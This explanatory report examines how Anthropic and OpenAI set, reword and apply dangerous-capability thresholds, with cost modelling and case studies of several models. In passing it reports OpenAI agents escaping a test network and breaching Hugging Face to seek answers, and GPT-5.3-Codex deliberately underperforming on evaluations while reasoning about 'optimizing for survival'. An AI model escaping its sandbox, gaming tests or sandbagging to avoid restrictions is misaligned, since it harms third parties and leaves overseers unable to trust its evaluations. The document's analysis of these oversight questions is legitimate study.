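| The comparison | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | World-leading specialists, across the whole development of a novel weapon |
| Anthropic's verdict | Not crossed, although many models give significant help if the words are taken literally | Not crossed, although its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift |

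Suppose a team of competent biologists has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a novel weapon, and a model raises that chance to 1 in 200 by finding the right papers, checking the team's designs and solving routine problems. The expected harm is now five times as large, so the model has significantly helped. But if the team still can't do the hardest step without a specialist it doesn't have, the model has not substituted for that specialist, and it stays below the threshold under the new wording.

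There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Many models have already crossed the old threshold if it is taken literally, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them need more protection. If the need for rare expertise is the main barrier to such attacks, the models to worry about are those that supply it. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic considers the change a clarification. That is a fair description of what happened inside the company, which already read the old wording narrowly, but the threshold did change for outsiders who had relied on that wording.

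The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could contribute to a novel weapon. In the example above, the model multiplies the danger without replacing anyone, so this omission could matter a great deal. thezvi also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of such objections several times in the report without changing its conclusions.

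The Next Web adds that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year. The new wording may have been unrelated to that decision, because the threshold for novel weapons is separate from the one for known weapons. But it would be easier to believe that the wording was only meant to be more precise if Anthropic had kept or strengthened every safeguard after the change.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

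OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards without changing the threshold if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability but lacks comparable protection.

If a rival's unfiltered model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, OpenAI's filters would prevent fewer attacks, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. The filters would still turn away as many legitimate users.

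OpenAI can use the clause only after rigorously confirming that such a release has happened, and can lower its requirements only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because the clause applies only when the rival's safeguards are poor, and it is easy to do better than that. Even if each company is right that it would add little to the existing danger, several could add to it in turn. Attackers could then choose among several capable models instead of having only one, and the others would remain available even if the first company later repaired its model.

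The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful condition because it gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and it does so without a separate announcement.

### The rewrite OpenAI has not finished

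OpenAI is now replacing a framework that was itself a rewrite of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, agreed that the new text was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it said the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it needed to be that the safeguards worked.

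That version also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi disagreed, pointing out that the first version had included a Critical level for models that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Thezvi thought a society-wide response might be necessary but did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the danger. In May 2026 "harmful manipulation" appeared in OpenAI's governance framework, with a risk tier that the company describes as subject to further research. OpenAI wrote that document to comply with Californian and European rules, so it probably restored the category because of those rules.

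In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, eleven days after its first warning about the model. Constantin reports that the company thought the framework, written mostly in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also connects the decision to Astra and to the Hugging Face breach.

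The old text still applied when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. That text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had not defined those standards in 2025, and it set out safeguards for Astra in the same post that announced the model's status. The people who decided what protection was sufficient therefore already knew which model it would apply to, which setting thresholds in advance is supposed to avoid.

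OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework since. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. The company was then still working on a framework "to codify these practices". On 18 November OpenAI said its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework made the group's review part of the procedure for every covered release. This loose phrase in a blog post may not mean the procedure has changed, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without the new framework.

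OpenAI does deserve credit for applying the existing threshold to Astra without rewording it first.

### Correcting a guess or moving the line

Companies defend these revisions as corrections to thresholds they wrote before the models existed, saying that testing has since shown which words were too vague and which tests didn't work. Critics reply that a threshold doesn't bind a company that can change it whenever a model gets close. Changing a published threshold does expose a company to criticism, as it did Anthropic, because outsiders can see the change. But that criticism may hurt the company less than delaying a product would.

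A company that changes a threshold when a model comes close to it may be trying to escape its own rule, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that. An honest company would often make the change at the same point, since vague wording rarely causes trouble until someone has to apply it to a real model. A change made long before any model comes near the threshold counts in the company's favour. Anthropic can claim this for its restructuring of the highest safety levels in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it made before its models reached those levels.

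The direction of the changes helps show whether the early thresholds were honest guesses. If they were, some should have been too lenient, and testing should lead companies to tighten their rules about as often as they loosen them. Anthropic's public log contains changes in both directions.

- In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work.
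- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research in two.
- On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. It first put that level of safeguards into force the same month.
- In 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause, gave the Trust more power over external reviews and reworded the threshold for novel weapons.

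The new thresholds of March 2025 covered abilities that Anthropic did not think its models had yet, so they added little burden at the time. The rules it loosened were mostly ones it was already struggling to meet or would soon have to meet. This pattern fits the critics' account better than the companies', although four entries from one company's log are weak evidence. Anthropic could also reply that it can only learn that a requirement is unrealistic by trying to meet it.

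Published reasons help if they are specific enough to be proven wrong. Anthropic's post on version 3.0 meets that standard, because another researcher could dispute its claims about the laboratory trial or about security against states. The short explanation for the new weapons threshold is not specific enough. Anthropic could support it by publishing evidence that scarce expertise is what holds attackers back and that models which help in other ways add little danger. The company has at least disclosed that its models may provide significant uplift, so readers can infer that the old wording, taken literally, might have led to a different conclusion.

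Review before a change would be stronger evidence than any explanation afterwards, particularly if the reviewers judged the new wording without knowing how the latest model had scored. Neither company has promised such a review. When OpenAI makes material changes to its governance framework, it informs a board committee and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes, but the new text may already be in force by the time outsiders read it.

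A company could also announce a new wording in advance and apply it only to models whose training begins after the announcement. If Anthropic had done this in May 2026, it would have had to judge the models it was already testing by the old wording. It could still have argued for its narrow reading of "significantly help", but only in public, about a particular model, and with the original threshold still in place.

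## What false alarms and misses cost the developer

Judging a finished model by a threshold's old wording can be expensive for the developer. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to pay for safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use it. The expense is much the same whether the alarm is true or false, because the developer can't tell which it is when the model crosses the threshold.

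### What a triggered threshold costs

The largest cost of a false alarm is probably delayed revenue. In the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic has to keep paying its bills while a release is delayed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company charges mostly by usage but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* puts its spending commitments at more than $500 billion.

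thezvi writes that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had grown 45% in three months. If all of that growth came from new models, and a threshold delayed every one of them by two weeks, revenue would be about 5.5% lower, a loss of $0.9 billion over a quarter of that size. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a company can often make up part of a delay.

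Some of the lost revenue may go to a rival. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. Customers seem to switch quickly. thezvi thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, when people disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. thezvi expects Anthropic to recover with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Six days after that release, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

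Safeguards also make the product worse for some legitimate customers. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before the model continued, while a flagged task in OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, which restricted sales of the capability that set Astra apart.

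False alarms also burden customers. If one stops the model halfway through checking a hospital's network, OpenAI may lose a little revenue, but the hospital has to find another way to do the work.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its pauses are therefore some of the only evidence of what an alarm costs a developer.

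After its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

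The Hindustan Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause, so it lost far less than that. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10% and the pause delayed it by two weeks, the loss would be about $150 million. The 10% is a guess, and the estimate leaves out idle staff and chips and customers who went elsewhere.

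OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work adds roughly 20% to that work's inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company would not pass this cost on to customers. It also reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, which makes the total hard to convert into dollars. At the 20% rate, a company that spent $1 billion running models for research and monitored half of that work would pay another $100 million. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, so monitoring is a real expense but probably an affordable one.

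The monitor can also raise false alarms. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has chosen to accept unnecessary interruptions, which is easier when each one interrupts work for a few hours than when it stops a product launch.

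The Astra alarm doesn't seem to have been false, since OpenAI later concluded that the model met its Critical threshold. But OpenAI would have faced the same delay up to that point if the extra tests had cleared the model. The delay caused by the alarm also can't be separated from the delay caused by the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down.

### What a miss costs

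The Hugging Face breach shows that a miss can harm the developer too. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents were taking a hacking test and escaped their closed-off network through previously unknown software flaws, apparently to look for the answers. OpenAI, which had left its monitoring off, then had to halt research, rebuild the environments its models run in, and bring in CrowdStrike, a security company, along with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, to investigate.

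OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. Running them on that one evaluation would surely have cost much less than the pauses that followed, so even a developer that thought only of its own money should have been more careful in this case.

In the same month as the breach, OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

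A miss discovered after release can cost the developer more. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that it might discover new capabilities only once customers had a model, and might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense". The company also expects that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand. Investors pay attention to these risks, and Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raises doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing.

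A miss at one company can also hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a good reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would share the harm from its mistake.

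Much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. OpenAI's account of its pauses covers the losses to its own research but not what Hugging Face had to spend on investigating the break-in and securing its systems. Hugging Face could at least identify who had attacked it. Identifying the attacker could be much harder after a biological attack planned with a chatbot's advice, and a court might struggle to decide how much difference the advice had made.

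The developer's share of the cost is likely to be smallest for the worst misses, because a court cannot make it pay more than it has and no payment can bring back people who have died. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could not compensate people for a trillion dollars of damage. Insurance might not cover the difference. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

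### The worked example with private costs

In the invented example used earlier, one model in ten is dangerous, a miss costs everyone together 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the best cut-off is about 48. Now suppose the developer bears the full cost of a false alarm but only 5% of the cost of a miss. To the developer, a miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off that minimises its own costs is:

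60 + 5 × ln[(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 5)] ≈ 63

The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real share. The next table shows how the result changes with other shares. The last column gives the cost to everyone for 1,000 models, counting the cost of one false alarm as 1.

| Share of a miss's cost that the developer bears | Developer's best cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
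| 100% | 48 | 58% | 1.4% | 660 |
| 50% | 51 | 44% | 3.2% | 720 |
| 20% | 56 | 27% | 8.1% | 1,060 |
| 5% | 63 | 10% | 24% | 2,490 |
| 1% | 71 | 1.8% | 54% | 5,410 |

At a share of 5%, the developer misses 24% of dangerous models instead of 1.4%, and the total cost is nearly four times as high. Raising the cut-off from 48 to 63 saves the developer about 320 units and costs everyone else about 2,150.

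The table also shows that a developer that bears half the cost of a miss chooses almost the same cut-off as one that bears all of it, and the total cost rises by less than a tenth. Making developers pay for a substantial part of the harm they cause may therefore be enough, and it is easier than making them pay for all of it.

The developer may not bear the whole cost of a false alarm either, as the hospital example suggests. If users bore half of it, a developer with a 5% share of the miss cost would choose a cut-off of about 59.5 and miss about 15% of dangerous models. Sharing the cost reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The reduction also depends on users putting up with the false alarms, because if they cancel their subscriptions, the developer bears that cost after all.

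An executive acting in good faith could arrive at 63 by estimating how each choice would affect the company. The calculation leaves out conscience, which may matter a great deal in companies where many employees joined because they feared the technology.

### Incentives that leave the number alone

A company can keep its published cut-off at 48 but in effect apply one of 63, most simply by putting less effort into elicitation. If better tools and more attempts would raise every model's score by 15 points and the company doesn't use them, a cut-off of 48 catches exactly the models that a cut-off of 63 would catch with proper testing. The company also saves money on testing.

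Private costs can also affect the final decision. Suppose a model scores 55, which is above the published cut-off. In the example, about 4% of models with that score are dangerous. The expected harm to everyone without safeguards is about 3.9 units, while the expected cost of a false alarm is just under 1 unit, so the safeguards are worth having. But the developer bears only about 0.2 of the 3.9 units. An executive who counts only the company's costs will look for a reason to overrule the alarm, and can usually find one in an ambiguous test result.

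The incentive can also affect how a company words a threshold, or how much of it the company writes down in advance. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time any model reached the third, ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Without those tests, the company had more freedom to decide later what would count as a warning.

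Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Because that revision came seven months before the release, it is weak evidence that the company changed the policy for Opus 4 in particular. But the company had still given up a promise that would have become expensive to keep as its models improved, and outsiders can't easily tell whether cost was the reason.

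### How competition can delay detection

A developer can also spend so little on testing that it never gets a score that could start a dispute over whether its model is dangerous. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how the detection of dangerous AI systems changes when competition reduces that spending.

In their model, danger runs along a single scale from 0 to 10. Each level has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are better. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test has detected something, so it can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate has the same value k at every level between the threshold and the model's true danger, the chance that the tests fail to show the model has crossed the threshold is:

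chance of a miss = e<sup>−k × distance above the threshold</sup>

For a model one unit above the threshold, the chance of a miss is 14% when k is 2, 61% when k is 0.5 and 90% when k is 0.1. Weaker tests (lower k) also underestimate danger by more. For models well up the scale, the estimate is too low by about 1 ÷ k on average, which is half a unit when k is 2 and two units when k is 0.5.

Gaps in testing at the top of the scale are especially harmful. In one scenario, where the threshold is at 5 and fairly weak tests cover the whole scale evenly, the chance of never detecting the crossing, even as models reach the top of the scale, is just under 10%. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests, that chance rises to 40%.

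Bova and colleagues then simulated a competitive market. Developers invest heavily in new tests at first, but the investment drops quickly as models become more capable and the rewards for releasing early grow. The estimate of danger improves for a while because the early tests still cover current models. Then models become too capable for those tests to cover. Soon after the threshold, the estimate falls far behind the actual danger, and the tests will probably never detect that a model has crossed the threshold. The early success makes this worse because people may have concluded that they understood the danger well.

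Bova and colleagues assumed, rather than showed, that competition causes developers to cut testing. They based this on earlier models of technology races and tentative evidence from the AI market, such as the short time that outside evaluators got with new models. Their simulation shows the pattern of failure that would follow. They couldn't estimate detection rates from real tests, and they say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The simulation also leaves out false alarms, so it can't show when more testing stops being worth the money.

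They list other ways testing can fail, including motivated reasoning, in which a company dismisses the first warnings as false positives and spends its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. They consider this common when a deadline is close. New tests designed to support the dismissal can then make later estimates worse, even though the original test detected the danger in time.

### Whether alarms are good for business

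Some critics think developers gain from raising alarms, because calling a model dangerous advertises it. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it was also, in their view, telling security companies and governments that it had a product worth buying. OpenAI still released the model in September, only about a month after its first warning. A company that visibly restrains itself may also persuade lawmakers that they don't need to intervene. If they do pass strict rules, a rich company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

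Several commentators have made parts of this argument. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the recent warnings might be publicity, as Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching their stock-market listings. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about existential risk has for years been a cheap way for Anthropic to set itself apart from its competitors. Anthropic also sees a commercial benefit in safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

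If critics are right about the publicity, it reduces the net cost of a false alarm and lowers the cut-off a developer would choose. But when the developer bears only 5% of the harm from misses, as in the example, publicity would have to offset around 95% of the cost of a false alarm to bring the cut-off back from 63 to 48. If it offset more than the full cost, the developer would do best to raise an alarm about nearly every model.

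Developers don't behave as if alarms were that profitable. They can get most of the publicity by publishing impressive test scores, without triggering a threshold or paying for safeguards. A general warning that AI may be dangerous costs even less, because it doesn't delay any particular product. Hall and The State of AI mostly discuss warnings of this kind, so even if they are right, that doesn't show that companies set their thresholds too low.

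Investors' reactions also count against the argument. According to Dagens PS, AI shares fell sharply when Amodei called in September for slower progress and other executives agreed. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit how it makes money from its best models. The analyst also considers safety central to Anthropic's brand, so the company may benefit from its reputation for caution but still lose money on each delay.

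Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of whether safety work is a commercial advantage, because a company has every reason to tell investors about one. Wang and Soni report that the prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" and competing for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. The company said the returns on its safety spending were unclear and did not disclose the total. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic wrote that it believed the market would reward safe AI but didn't claim that this had happened yet. It also warned that its governance, which gives the founders lasting control, could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

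The State of AI points out that risk factors carry legal liability, which makes them more credible than ordinary marketing. But liability also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so the length of the risk section is weaker evidence than it might seem. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings, told CBS News that long lists are common. thezvi read the final version and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If that is right, the company expects costly caution to put investors off.

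The effect on regulation could help or hurt the developer. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, which may have earned it some goodwill. But telling a government that a model can break into critical systems also gives officials a reason to take control of it. The government-ordered suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which lasted several weeks, shows how much a developer can lose when officials intervene.

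The claim about rivals is more plausible for laws than for a company's own thresholds. The Hindustan Times notes a suspicion that developers' calls for strict regulation are partly an attempt to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A law that such models couldn't meet would protect the companies that sell access to closed ones. A threshold in OpenAI's own framework doesn't restrict its competitors. If OpenAI expected strict safeguards to give it an advantage, it would also have little use for the clause that lets it relax them when a rival is less careful.

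## Decisions made when tests could not rule a capability out

In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex because their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, even though the companies bear the cost of false alarms. OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026, and in that case it later concluded that the model did have the capability.

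### What it takes to rule a capability out

A rule-in standard requires safeguards once there is good evidence that a model has the dangerous capability, while a rule-out standard requires them unless there is good evidence that it doesn't. Anthropic's policy used a rule-out standard in 2025. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that it had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

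The choice of standard matters most when the tests are weak. Suppose testers give a model ten chances to complete a cyberattack and it fails every time. Under a rule-in standard, the developer can release the model because the testers have no evidence of danger. Under a rule-out standard, the testers must also work out how capable a model could be and still fail all ten attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten about 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 26%. They would need 59 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

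Under a rule-in standard, which requires safeguards only if tests show that the model has the capability, small tests tend to clear the model. Under a rule-out standard, which requires safeguards unless tests show that the capability is absent, small tests tend to trigger safeguards, so a developer who wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to test more thoroughly.

The rule-out standard gives much less protection if the tests consistently underestimate the model. Three hundred failures are weak evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers used a poor harness or the model underperformed deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival"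 by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI does guard against the simpler problem of a model getting a low score by declining to answer. It counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and applied the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. Opus 4's result in the uplift trial came close to the cut-off, and Anthropic reported that Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially more risk in parts of the route to a weapon. But the model did slightly worse than its predecessors on questions about biological weapons, and Deloitte's staff thought its errors would still have stopped many attackers. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was unsure whether it could rule out the risk of the model helping a novice terrorist, according to TIME's *New Claude Model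 Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The new safeguards included filters that check requests and replies in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under that limit, which gives staff a chance to notice.

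Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate questions, but it reported no delay to the release. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started on these measures before it had a model that needed them, because it expected one soon. Anthropic also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic kept its older, weaker safeguards for Sonnet 4, although the evidence for clearing the model was not especially strong. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, between Anthropic's cut-offs of 50% and 80%, where more evaluation was needed. The uplift trial's result of 1.70 was reassuring, but the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests and did not expect them to change its decision. Anthropic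 was probably right, since Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4 on the most relevant tests, but a strict rule-out standard would have required the further tests before release.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

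OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows little improvement on the automated biology tests. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology questions. It was better than they were at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%.

Outside testers found clearer gains. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

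SecureBio may have underestimated the agent on other questions. During the tests, the agent stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it then scored lower than o3. A developer that wanted to clear the agent could have cited those scores.

OpenAI said it rated the agent High because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and several small improvements could add up to a large one. Comparing each model only with the last can miss this kind of cumulative gain. But one of those earlier models was o3, which OpenAI had released in April without High safeguards. If the agent's small gains meant the capability could no longer be ruled out, the case for clearing o3 can't have been very strong.

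*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ChatGPT Agent was the first system OpenAI claimed was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities. One of those safeguards was a pair of filters. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second checks whether a reply would help someone make a weapon. On deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of the content it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous replies, and it released the agent on the day it announced the rating.

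### GPT-5.3-Codex and the three canaries

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, so it concluded only that it couldn't rule High out.

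With this method, one low score can keep a model below High. That is reasonable if an attacker really needs all three skills and the tests measure them well. But if each test independently had a 10% chance of underestimating a dangerous model, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did and the safeguards were not applied.

OpenAI's own tests and those of Irregular, an outside security laboratory, showed different patterns.

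| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles (OpenAI) | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Attacks on web applications (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on simulated networks (OpenAI) | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |

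OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* calls GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and the company later explained that the model had not been consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with the web-application test, on which GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed by three percentage points. The test consisted of 34 challenges, each run three times, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI did not publish the cut-off, but if it lay between 87% and 90%, chance could easily have decided which model met it. The results on the simulated networks are better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more dangerous.

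GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI could have treated this result as evidence for clearing the model, but it chose the higher rating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), which was more definite than the company's own report.

Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored users more closely and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The rating doesn't seem to have delayed the main release. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, while API access would come later. OpenAI may have delayed API access because of the rating or for an unrelated reason.

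### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI raised its first alarm about Astra on 7 August 2026, after only a few days of preliminary evaluations, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that this was partly because some of the answers were in its training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

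Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results are more convincing than the evidence behind any of the three earlier alarms, because Astra did much of what the threshold describes. But the threshold requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's public examples come from only one browser, its V8 engine and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same to many other systems, and here it chose the more cautious answer.

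Astra is the only one of the four models whose release OpenAI or Anthropic reported delaying. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards, including the model's own refusals. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The delay is the best evidence that a developer will raise an expensive alarm while still uncertain whether it is warranted.

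### Findings that models were below the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has repeatedly judged its models to be below its higher weapons threshold. In May 2025 it found Opus 4 far from that threshold, which then concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The model had done about as well as its predecessor on tests of creative biology and short computational tasks, and outside experts thought it was unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons. Anthropic did not treat the creative biology test as strong evidence. The test had no measured human baseline, and models had probably already passed the score of about 10% that SecureBio's researchers expected from human experts.

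The margin had narrowed by late 2025. In the trial with experts, the uplift from Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the warning sign of 2. In April 2026, people who used Mythos Preview to plan an attack still made critical errors. The online summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In August the company again placed its models below the higher threshold, this time under the new wording.

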